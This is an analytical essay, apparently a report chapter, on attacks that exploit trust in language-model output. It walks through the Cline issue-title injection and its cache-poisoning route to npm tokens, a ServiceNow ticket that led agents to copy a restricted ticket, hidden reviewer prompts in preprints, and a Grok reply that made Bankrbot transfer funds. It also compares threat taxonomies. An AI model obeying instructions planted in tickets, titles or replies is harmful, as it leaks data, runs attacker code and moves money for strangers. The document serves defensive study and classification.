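Cross-site scripting and leaks through images are ordinary software flaws that attackers now reach through a model. A developer can fix them without changing the model or asking users to be more careful. Encoding the model's output does not stop an attack that uses an invented package, because the name is valid, the package exists and the installer works as designed. The attack depends on a programmer or agent trusting that the package is genuine because the model recommended it. The Cline attack also depended on trust, since someone had let a model act on messages from strangers.

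News coverage often describes all of these cases as deceiving an AI. In *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, Okemwa (2026) presents SearchLeak as a case of AI "gullibility". This language is arguably right where a model has to accept a claim. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers behind the llms.txt test, told an interviewer that agents and the people supervising them both treat vendors' documents "as ground truth". The agent acts on a false claim because of the claim's source, as the payment software did in the clerk's case.

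The argument against calling this social engineering is that a browser can't be persuaded. It runs a script because the script is in the page, whether the text came from a model, a web form or the site's own programmers. The term fits the model's acceptance of a false instruction, but not what the browser or installer does afterwards. It also points developers towards the wrong fix. Two of SearchLeak's three flaws were in how Microsoft displayed HTML and handled requests through Bing. A model that was harder to mislead might have blocked Varonis' prompt, but both flaws would have remained for any attacker whose prompt got through.

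## Outputs that software treats as a decision or an order

Many programs take only a score, a label, a verdict or a short instruction from a model and act on it. Such a decision output contains no markup for a browser to render or command for a shell to run, but it can still be wrong. The harm comes from what the receiving program does next, such as closing a case, rejecting an applicant or sending money. Developers can't prevent this harm just by encoding the output correctly for each program that receives it.

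### A correctly formed answer can be false

Large companies run software that raises an alert when something on their network looks suspicious, such as an unfamiliar program on an employee's laptop. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so a company might have a language model sort them. For each alert, the model returns the alert's number, a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Another program closes any alert that the model labels "benign" with a score above 0.95 and sends the rest to human analysts.

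An intruder then installs a password stealer on a laptop. Alerts usually quote text from the event that triggered them, including file names, and the intruder has given the stealer a file name that presents it as an approved test. The model reads the name and returns "benign, 0.97". The receiving program checks that the alert number matches an open alert, that "benign" is a permitted label, and that 0.97 lies between 0 and 1. The answer passes these checks, and because 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.95, the program closes the alert.

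The checks are useful because they would catch a missing field or a misspelled label. But "benign, 0.97" has the same form whether the laptop is clean or infected. To find out whether the label is correct, the company would need evidence that the intruder didn't write, such as a record of which programs its IT staff had approved.

The confidence score offers less protection than it seems to. If the model writes the number itself, text that changes the label can change the number too. Even if the score is well calibrated, so that 97 percent of past alerts scored 0.97 really were benign, that rate describes the alerts the company normally gets. Once an intruder has found wording that produces a score of 0.97, the score will be misleading for every malicious alert that contains it.

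### How far one manipulation can spread

Suppose the model handles 10,000 alerts a day, closing 8,000 automatically and sending 2,000 to analysts. An intruder who talks one analyst into closing an alert may have to start again with the next, but wording that works on the model, such as a file name, can be reused with almost no effort. If the intruder's activity causes 100 alerts a day, the same file name could close 700 in a week, and it might also work at other companies that use the same product.

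The attack stays hidden only if the wording works nearly every time, because each failure sends an alert to an analyst. If it works 90 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that ten alerts all close is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). For 50 alerts, it is about 0.5 percent. Most attacks in the experiments on agents succeeded far less than 90 percent of the time. However, an intruder who can get the same product can practise on it first, and an analyst may not see the importance of one odd alert among 2,000.

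The company could also have people review a random 1 percent of the closed alerts, or about 80 a day. The chance that the sample includes at least one of *k* malicious alerts is 1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. The reviewer then has to recognise the alert as malicious. In Bono's experiment, 54 percent of analysts caught a malicious email that the AI agent had wrongly labelled safe. The last column of this table applies that rate to the reviewers.

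| Malicious alerts closed | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance that a reviewer recognises one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 24% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% |

Random review therefore limits how long an intruder can reuse a manipulation. An intruder who causes 100 alerts a day has about a two-in-three chance of being discovered within two days, and the reviewer can then search the other closed alerts for the same wording. Random review is unlikely to catch an intruder who needs to hide only one alert. It also takes place after the alert has closed, when the passwords may already have been stolen.

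An attacker might instead want the model to raise too many alarms. Smith and Ingram list flooding a system with false positives among attackers' new objectives. In this example, 2,000 extra alarms a day would double the analysts' work and could delay their response to a real intrusion. Smith and Ingram also describe agents that could read network logs, detect anomalies and start countermeasures on their own. An attacker who got such an agent to classify normal activity as malicious might cause it to disconnect a healthy server.

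Smith and Ingram describe this agent to illustrate the technology, not to report an attack, and the alert-closing example is also hypothetical. Bono's experiment comes closest to measuring the effect, but it tested people rather than an automated pipeline.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Attempts to manipulate models that grade or review are better documented. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints (research papers posted before formal peer review) contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers* describes a separate count by the journal Nature, which found 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature's count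 of institutions is probably so much higher because Nikkei Asia counted only those of the lead authors.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) also found 18 papers whose authors had hidden instructions in white text or microscopic type, and sorted the instructions into four types. The simplest asked for a positive review, while the most elaborate gave the model a detailed evaluation framework. These counts probably miss some cases, because researchers searched for known phrases in public papers. An author could put an instruction in the confidential version that a conference reviews and remove it before posting the paper.

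The instructions may have had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) put one of the hidden prompts from these preprints into a paper and asked a model for a review. The model still listed weaknesses, although the prompt told it not to. It rated the paper very highly, but it also did so without the prompt. This was a simple test of a crude prompt, so a better one might still work.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites controlled experiments in which researchers shifted AI reviewers' judgments without improving the scientific evidence. Some did so without hidden text. An author can ask a model to review a paper, revise the presentation and repeat until the score goes up. This is hard to police because honest authors also revise papers to make them clearer. Wang and colleagues add that a change in score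 with the science held constant shows that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but not that a conference would have decided differently.

A manipulated review can affect a decision only if a reviewer submits the model's text and the conference's organisers treat it as an expert's judgment. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) showed that reviewers do submit such text. They hid their own instructions in the papers they sent out, so that any review written by a model would contain subtle signs of it. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* acknowledges that the method was easy to circumvent and might catch only the most careless reviewers, who gave a model the whole paper and pasted its answer into the review form.

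ICML's hidden instructions caught hundreds of reviewers using language models, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The conference rejected just under 500 papers over violations of its policy on AI reviews. It acted only against reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use language models. They had a strong reason to check for anything that might expose them, yet they submitted text that the hidden instructions had changed. The organisers did not ask the models for favourable verdicts, which a reviewer might have noticed more easily. Still, the operation is much stronger evidence than the preprint counts that hidden text in a paper can reach the people who decide on it.

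None of these counts or tests identifies a paper that a conference accepted because of a hidden instruction. ICML nevertheless treats the attempt as misconduct. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it compares hiding a prompt to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

Model outputs may come to influence decisions more directly. Wang and colleagues describe a large trial at another conference, AAAI-26, that made AI reviews part of the official process. An instruction hidden in a paper submitted there could work even if no reviewer broke the rules.

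### How a bug report could reach Cline's users

The attack on the coding tool Cline went through several programs, and only one of them acted directly on a model's output. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who found the underlying flaw, describes the route in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automatic workflow to their GitHub repository in which a Claude model read each new issue, analysed the problem and responded. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, which inserted the issue's title directly into the model's prompt, and the model could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concludes that this arrangement was equivalent to giving every GitHub user access to the shell.

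Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the repository. In an issue title, he wrote that the model needed to install a certain package before it could continue. The model installed it in every attempt. Installing the package automatically ran a script inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect the script first.

The workflow had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release, but it shared a cache with the workflow that built Cline's nightly test version. A cache stores files so that programs don't have to download them again. An attacker's script could fill the cache beyond its 10 GB limit, causing GitHub to delete the oldest files, and then save altered files under the names that the nightly build used. When the build ran at about 2 a.m., it would load these files and expose the tokens for publishing Cline. Those tokens also worked for the main releases.

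| Component | What it accepted | Why it accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage model | An instruction in an issue title | The title was part of its prompt |
| Shell | A command to install a package | The model had permission to run commands |
| Nightly build | Altered files | They had the expected names in the shared cache |
| npm registry | A new release of Cline | The publisher had a valid token |
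| Developers' computers | The new release | It came from Cline's usual page on npm |

The shell accepted the model's output, and the later steps relied on a cache, a token and a registry, as they would have without a model involved. The triage workflow was dangerous because of what other programs would accept from the cache. Someone who looked only at the workflow's own permissions would probably have judged it safe, because its access to the code was read-only.

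Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no answer after several attempts, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it checked showed no active tokens, so the company told Khan it had revoked them all. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish the release that installed OpenClaw. That release did not change Cline's main program, and the company says nobody took any user data. The editor extensions, which account for most of Cline's millions of installations, were not affected.

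According to the account that LWN relayed, the attack began with an instruction in an issue title. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he doesn't know how they got in and calls the triage workflow only the most obvious path. Cline's account explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't identify the issue used in the attack. The token was certainly misused, and a model probably followed an instruction planted in an issue title, as one did in Khan's test, but that hasn't been proven.

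### A ticket that recruited a second agent

An agent can also act on an order from another agent. Ferrag and colleagues describe new protocols, such as Agent-to-Agent, that let agents made by different developers exchange messages and work together. A message can follow such a protocol and still contain an order that its sender had no right to give.

In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed how this could happen in Now Assist, a set of agents from ServiceNow, whose software many organisations use to handle IT support requests. When a Now Assist agent can't finish a task alone, it can recruit another, and a component called the orchestrator looks for the agent best suited to the job. By default, agents published to the same chat channel join the same team and can discover one another, which AppOmni says customers often don't realise.

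Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then logged in as an ordinary user who could create tickets but not read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, he wrote that any agent reading it had to start by copying the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, and could ask other agents for help.

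When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket, it passed the request to the second agent, which opened the restricted ticket and copied its contents into Costello's ticket, where the ordinary user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to send email to outsiders and to give an ordinary user the administrator's role.

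Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who started the task. Here that was the administrator, who had asked only for a category, so the second agent had the access it needed. The first agent treated the ticket's text as part of its task and sent a request to the second, which treated that request as part of what the administrator had asked for. This was another confused deputy, but the order passed through two programs, and the second did not need to read the original ticket.

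This was a researcher's demonstration, and AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents. The attack worked only when settings let the agents use their tools without a person approving each action. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. That response is defensible for the recruiting feature, which is supposed to let agents share work. It is less convincing for the defaults, because an administrator who hadn't noticed that the agents were on the same team would have had no reason to separate them.

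### A trading bot that obeyed Grok

In May 2026, an attacker used a public reply from Grok, xAI's chatbot, to take money through Bankrbot, another AI system. Grok answers people who tag it on the social network X. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and Grok's account had one. Whoever controlled Grok's account could control the wallet by posting from the account.

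According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token that unlocked Bankrbot's full ability to make transfers. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that the attacker then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. The reply contained an order to send tokens to the attacker, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000.

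The evidence that Bankrbot acted on Grok's output is good. Bankr itself said that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr", and the transfer is visible on a public blockchain. It is less certain that the attacker used Morse code. The attacker deleted the original post, so CryptoSlate had to rely on other people's posts about it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) uses "reportedly" for nearly every step.

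If the reconstruction is right, Grok's reply may have been an accurate translation. Bankrbot mistook a sentence in that reply for an order from the wallet's owner, when Grok was only repeating what a stranger had written. A program that takes orders from a model therefore has to establish who authorised them, even when the model's output is correct.

Bankr's founder said that an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing an injected instruction to another. The developers left this rule out when they rewrote the software, but have since added a stricter version. Account owners can now also switch off transactions requested through replies on X.

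Bankr said that 80 percent of the money had been returned. A group representing DRB holders told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details. The recovery is therefore not evidence that such transfers are easy to reverse.

The much larger theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports Binance's explanation that the hackers reached an internal AI tool through one engineer's computer and used it to compromise two colleagues' machines. The case is not comparable because nothing in that explanation shows that a person or program relied on the tool's output.

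### Errors that later steps inherit

A false output can spread when later steps treat it as fact. Suppose the company with the alert-sorting model keeps a history of every file that has caused an alert. After the model returns "benign, 0.97" for the password stealer, another program records the file as "previously cleared". The next time the file causes an alert, the model receives this history with the new details, which favors another "benign" result. The intruder may no longer need the misleading file name. At the end of the week, a third program counts the confirmed incidents, finds none on that laptop, and lowers the laptop's monitoring priority.

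Each program after the first has processed its input correctly. However, "previously cleared" omits the doubt implied by the original score, and the weekly count contains no reference to the file. If an analyst later reopens the first alert, the history and the laptop's priority will stay wrong unless someone knows which records depended on that alert.

Accidental errors also accumulate in a pipeline. If each of five steps is right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the result, the result is right about 90 percent of the time. A company can reduce these errors by improving any of the steps. But if an attacker has corrupted the first step, making the other four more accurate won't help, because they will still pass on the false verdict.

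Smith and Ingram warn that manipulated outputs could cause cascading failures in systems that depend on them. The Cline attack shows how this works with files, since the nightly build used whatever was in the cache without checking which workflow had put it there. Wang and colleagues describe a slower version in research, where papers, reviews and decisions become source material for later AI systems, including AI reviewers. A paper that got a favourable review through a hidden instruction could then influence how a model judges other work. They find much less direct evidence for this influence than for the manipulation itself, and point out that reuse alone doesn't prove it. A researcher would have to trace how a particular paper or review affected a later system.

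### Several checks that share one model

A company might try to catch false verdicts by running several AI checks on each alert. Suppose it runs three, and each misses 10 percent of malicious alerts. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same malicious alert only about once in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three use the same model, they may fail on the same alerts, and in the worst case they all miss 100 in 1,000, as many as a single check would.

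An attacker makes the worst case more likely by choosing text that exploits a weakness in the shared model. The company might give the three checks different prompts, telling one to sort the alert, another to look for mistakes and a third to approve the closure. This could catch some manipulations, but all three would still read the intruder's file name. If the second and third also saw the first verdict, they would be even more likely to agree with it.

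Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Suppose a manipulation deceives each of two models 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would deceive both 1 percent of the time. If the second model failed in 44 to 81 percent of the cases where the first did, it would deceive both 4.4 to 8.1 percent of the time. The overlap may be smaller between two models of similar strength, since Claude Opus 4.5 was unusually resistant to attack.

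Agreement between such checks can also make people too confident. An analyst may reasonably think an alert is safer if three checks marked it as benign instead of one, without knowing that all three used the same model to read the same file name. The clerk would have a similar problem if a second AI assistant confirmed the supplier's account number after reading the fraudster's email. Calling the supplier on a number the clerk already had would be a better check because the fraudster has no influence over the answer.

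## How threat taxonomies classify these attacks

Security teams usually take their names for these attacks from a threat taxonomy, a structured list of attack types that helps them plan tests, choose defences and record incidents. A team that works through such a list will probably not test for attacks missing from the list. If two companies use different lists, they may record the same attack under different names, which makes their figures hard to combine.

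In the attack on Gemini's email summaries, hidden text in an email led to a false warning about a stolen password. This attack is a good case for comparing taxonomies because it is simple and involves both a hijacked model and a deceived person.

### What each taxonomy sorts by

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, sorts them by technique, or what the attacker does. The most relevant technique is AML.T0067, "LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation", which covers the links, citations and other parts of an answer that make it look trustworthy. According to MITRE, manipulating them helps attackers keep operating in the victim's environment without its users noticing. This definition, in which deception is mainly a way to stay hidden, doesn't fit well with the false bank account that Zenity got Copilot to display, where the attacker's whole aim was for an employee to believe the answer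 and send the money.

MITRE also publishes D3FEND, a catalogue of defences. It connects attacks to defences through the digital objects both involve, such as files or network traffic. D3FEND's page for AML.T0067 lists no objects yet, so teams that look up the technique there will find no suggested defences.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, sorts attacks on generative models by the attacker's objective: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output (an "integrity violation"), extracting private information, or getting around restrictions on how people may use the system. One method it covers, indirect prompt injection, can serve more than one of these objectives.

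*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) also starts from objectives but divides them much more finely, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Below these are procedures, the specific instructions and tools that attackers use, which change too quickly to be worth counting. The report separately lists 25 categories of harmful content. The objective closest to the Gemini case is "Goal Hijacking", which includes prompt injection. "Communication Compromise" is also relevant because it covers attackers who intercept, alter or impersonate communications between an AI system and its users.

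Chang and colleagues at Cisco rated their own framework and the other taxonomies on seven dimensions, such as whether they cover supply chains and systems with several agents. They gave their own framework full marks on all seven, and gave ATLAS, NIST and OWASP full marks on one dimension each. This result isn't surprising, since Cisco chose the dimensions. None of the dimensions covers the person who relies on the output.

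OWASP's lists differ from these because they rank risks to help developers decide what to work on first. One list covers language-model applications and the other covers agents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP applies the first when the model is a component inside an application and the second when it is an actor with tools and memory. OWASP says that neither list is complete without the other.

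The relevant risks in the 2026 list for applications are prompt injection, misinformation and improper output handling. "Misinformation" is broader here than in everyday use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. It can occur without an attacker, since its causes include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data.

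Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP published in December 2025, has two entries that closely match these attacks. ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", covers polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. ASI08, "Cascading Failures", covers false signals that do more damage as they spread through automated pipelines. The announcement says the ten risks are not theoretical and names a real incident or demonstration for six of them, but not for ASI08 or ASI09. For ASI09, better evidence comes from experiments such as Bono's, in which nearly half of the analysts accepted a false verdict that a malicious email was safe.

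"AI Agent Traps", a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, sorts attacks by the part of the system they target. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* lists the six targets as an agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, the interactions between several agents, and the human supervisor. Attacks on the supervisor turn a compromised agent against the person overseeing it, by misleading them or wearing down their attention. One co-author wrote on X that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. But the paper describes the human category as largely unexplored, and predicts that it will become more important as people use more agents. These statements can both be true, since a few demonstrations don't show how often an attack works or on whom.

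### The Gemini case in six taxonomies

The table applies each taxonomy's definitions to the Gemini attack. The labels are a matter of judgment, and another analyst might reasonably choose differently.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Labels for the Gemini case | Where the deceived person appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | Prompt injection; trusted output components manipulation (AML.T0067) | In the definition of AML.T0067, as a user who might notice the attacker |
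| OWASP applications list (2026) | Risk in an application | Prompt injection; misinformation | In the definition of misinformation, as someone making a decision |
| OWASP agentic list | Risk from an agent | Agent goal hijack (ASI01); human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | In ASI09, if the summariser counts as an agent |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacker's objective | Indirect prompt injection, as an integrity violation | No category of their own |
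| Cisco | Attacker's objective, then technique | Goal hijacking; arguably communication compromise | As one end of the communication |
| DeepMind's "AI Agent Traps" | Part of the system attacked | Content injection trap; human-in-the-loop trap | In a category of their own |

Most of the taxonomies give the attack at least two labels because it has several steps. In OWASP's applications list, "prompt injection" describes how the attacker influenced Gemini, and "misinformation" describes the false warning that resulted. A team that recorded only "prompt injection" would know to look at how the email tool handles hidden text, but its records wouldn't show that the recipient was at risk of phoning a criminal.

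OWASP seems to have recognised that one attack can fit several entries. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, risks that make an attack worse in the middle, and final impacts at the centre. Improper output handling and excessive agency are both in the middle ring. A team can use this arrangement to describe one attack as a path through several entries instead of choosing one.

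### Where the deceived person has no entry

The NIST taxonomy is the clearest example of a classification that leaves out the effect on the recipient. Its objectives describe what an attacker does to an AI system or its data, or how they misuse the system. The false Gmail warning is an integrity violation because Gemini produced output that served the attacker. That classification is accurate, but it would be the same whether the recipient disbelieved the warning or called the number.

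Part of the reason is that computer security has traditionally focused on access. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, treats the confused deputy as a problem of excess privileges, but the Gemini attacker relied on Google's credibility and needed no extra privileges.

OWASP's agentic list has an entry for the deceived person, ASI09, but the Gemini case fits it only loosely. In ASI09, the person approves an action that an agent proposes. Gemini didn't ask for approval, and any phone call would have been the recipient's own action. A simple summariser is also closer to a component than to an actor, which would put it on OWASP's applications list instead. A company that consulted only that list would find the deceived person in the definition of misinformation, alongside automated workflows and accidental errors.

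The false cruise-line number deceived a real customer, but it is harder to classify. AML.T0067 covers attackers who use prompts to manipulate an answer, whereas these scammers only had to post the number on ordinary web pages. It also isn't an indirect prompt injection, because that requires planted instructions. OWASP's misinformation entry fits well, but it doesn't distinguish a scammer's number from an honest mistake.

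Output that another program acts on can be just as hard to classify. If Grok accurately translated the Morse code message, its reply to Bankrbot was not misinformation. OWASP's agentic list has an entry for insecure communication between agents, whose description mentions spoofed messages, but Grok's account really did post this one. OWASP's term "excessive agency" fits better. It covers weaknesses that let a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, usually because the system has too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. That label applies to Bankrbot's power to move money, but does little to explain why it mistook a translation for an order.

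Planted memories fit most of the taxonomies easily. OWASP's agentic list puts them under memory and context poisoning, and DeepMind's paper puts them among the traps aimed at memory. The 2026 applications list has widened prompt injection to include instructions that persist in memory. An attack that changes a stored file or database is easier to classify than one that changes what a person believes, probably because security teams already have names for what was altered.

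Translating between taxonomies only partly solves these problems. OWASP's 2026 document has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and the agentic list. Invicti's list of the nine doesn't include NIST AI 100-2, Cisco's framework or "AI Agent Traps". The appendix includes two other NIST documents, but they cover AI risk management in general and don't catalogue attacks.

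### OWASP's 2026 reordering

OWASP published the third edition of its applications list in early August 2026. The ten risks are largely the same as in the 2025 edition, but their order changed.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
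| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Earlier editions relied on the judgment of people who build, attack and defend these systems. For 2026, OWASP also used records of what had gone wrong. Its September announcement, OWASP (2026), mentions only "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but Steve Wilson, who founded the list, gave the numbers to ReversingLabs, a security company. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It then built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 (86 percent) had enough detail to sort.

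The practitioners' vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders told readers of the 2026 document that they didn't want one unusual year of data to override the practitioners. They thought a one-quarter weight was enough to change a risk's rank when the data and the vote disagreed strongly.

Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, a gap Invicti describes as the widest in the list. Misinformation rose two places, which OWASP explains by saying that a wrong answer now often leads directly to a wrong action, because software and agents act on model output. The 2025 entry was mostly about users who trusted fluent answers too much.

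This is good evidence that false output causes trouble, but it doesn't show that attackers are producing more of it. In Invicti's own example, which involves no attacker, an assistant reviewing code invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. To learn how much of the increase involved deception, someone would have to sort the incidents again by whether anyone caused the error deliberately.

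Improper output handling fell five places, further than any other risk. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, said it dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". Invicti gives the same explanation. That explanation is probably right about excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation, which all climbed, but it doesn't explain why hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses, the two risks directly above improper output handling, overtook it even though each fell a place. Output handling must also have scored lower than those two under OWASP's method.

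Developers still need to encode model output despite the entry's lower rank. In 2026, OWASP widened the entry to include terminals and programming tools that act on hidden control characters in a model's text, and applications that automatically load images or other material from an address the model supplies. Attackers can use this automatic loading to steal private data, as in the image attacks described earlier. The risk is unusual among the ten because developers already know how to prevent much of it.

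### Why a rank isn't a success rate

OWASP's incident data can't be used to calculate an attack's success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The data includes only some of the successful attacks, because many are never reported, and it doesn't include the number of attempts. Suppose criminals try one attack a million times and it works once in every 10,000 attempts, and they try a second attack 200 times and it works half the time. Each produces 100 incidents, so they look equally common in a database, even though the second is 5,000 times as likely to succeed per attempt.

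Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third edition in a row, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the raw incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP argues that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach public databases and the count understates the risk. That is plausible, and consistent with the improved results of some newer models, but the low count alone can't confirm it. The count would also be low if few criminals had tried the attack, or if victims seldom discovered that a hidden instruction was responsible. For example, a clerk who paid the wrong account might report invoice fraud without learning that the AI assistant had read a planted email.

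How people label incidents may also affect the count. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record one label, an injection that exposed private emails could count as sensitive information disclosure, and the Gemini attack could count as misinformation. Prompt injection would then look rarer because it usually starts an attack, while databases tend to record how an attack ended.

The positions also don't show how far apart the risks are. OWASP may have combined scores from the vote and the incident data, in which case the risks in sixth and seventh place could be almost tied or very different. It does not appear to have averaged each risk's positions in the two sources. Prompt injection was first in the vote and no better than eleventh in the data, so its weighted average would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information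 disclosure. If that means it was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have ranked above prompt injection, which OWASP put first.

Practitioners' votes reflect what they worry about, and many of them work in security companies. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, points out that Wilson is both a leader of the project and chief AI officer at Exabeam, which sells security software. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, and the combined view of hundreds of practitioners is a sensible starting point for a company choosing what to test first. But the list doesn't measure how likely the assistant at the clerk's company is to repeat a fraudster's account number. To estimate that, the company would need to test its own assistant over a known number of attempts, as the benchmarks for agents do.

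### Product vulnerability or deceived user

Researchers usually report these attacks to the company that makes the product, which decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. Companies normally agree that it does if an attacker's text makes an assistant leak files. They disagree more when the assistant only displays something false and a person has to act on it for the attack to work.

Three companies received reports of nearly the same attack, a false security warning in an AI summary, and responded differently. Microsoft gave the Copilot attack a public vulnerability identifier, while Google said it was strengthening Gemini's defences. OpenAI first responded that the attack on ChatGPT was "Not Reproducible", which left open whether a working version would count as a vulnerability.

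Other responses concerned what a product is supposed to do. ServiceNow, for example, said it intended its agents to recruit one another. Some vendors marked Zenity's reports "won't fix", but that label alone doesn't show whether they thought the behaviour was acceptable or just too hard to change.

There are reasonable arguments for treating a false summary as deception of the user rather than as a vulnerability. The attacker gains no access, and nothing happens unless the user makes a call or clicks a link. An ordinary email program also displays fraudulent messages, and nobody calls that a flaw in the program. A vulnerability also normally has a fix, so customers can check whether their version includes it. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a vendor that listed each successful new wording as a separate vulnerability would never finish.

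The comparison with an email program is the weakest of these arguments. An email program shows a message as coming from its sender, whereas Gemini presented the attacker's warning in its own summary, and the recipient couldn't see the hidden text that had produced it. Permiso's tests also show that the maker's choices matter, because the same company's assistant was cautious in one window and compliant in another, while the recipient was equally gullible in both. Microsoft fixed the behaviour that Permiso reported, although no vendor can rule out every future injection.

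OWASP has moved towards the researchers' view. Its 2025 entry on misinformation focused on people who trusted answers too much, but Eric reports that in the 2026 version OWASP treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system rather than the user's carelessness. OWASP writes its lists to tell developers what to fix, so it isn't a neutral judge of individual reports. Still, the change makes it harder for a developer to cite the list to blame the user.

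It is more useful to ask whether the product hid the source of the attacker's words than whether a person had to act. By that test, the Gemini and Copilot warnings were product vulnerabilities, and so was the false bank account in Copilot, which appeared beside a reference to a genuine company file. The cruise-line number is less clear. If Google's answer linked to the page the number came from, a careful reader could have checked it, but presenting a number as the company's own still adds credibility that the page didn't have. The shared conversations that infected Mac users are a different case, because those pages showed what the assistants had really written and the providers contributed mainly by hosting them under a trusted web address.

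The decision affects more than any reward the researcher receives. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. A manufacturer that regards false summaries as user deception may conclude that it has nothing to report. Constantin notes that the Act applies to products and not to how a customer deploys an agent, so a manufacturer could also argue that the customer was responsible for a dangerous combination of settings.

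DeepMind's researchers describe a related "accountability gap". If a compromised agent commits a financial crime, it is unclear whether the agent's operator, the company that provided the model, or the owner of the website that misled it should be held responsible. The researchers want future rules to distinguish web content that happens to confuse an agent from traps built as attacks. That distinction would be easy to draw in the cases above, since the attackers all intended to deceive, but it wouldn't settle what the product's maker owes the person who believed the answer.

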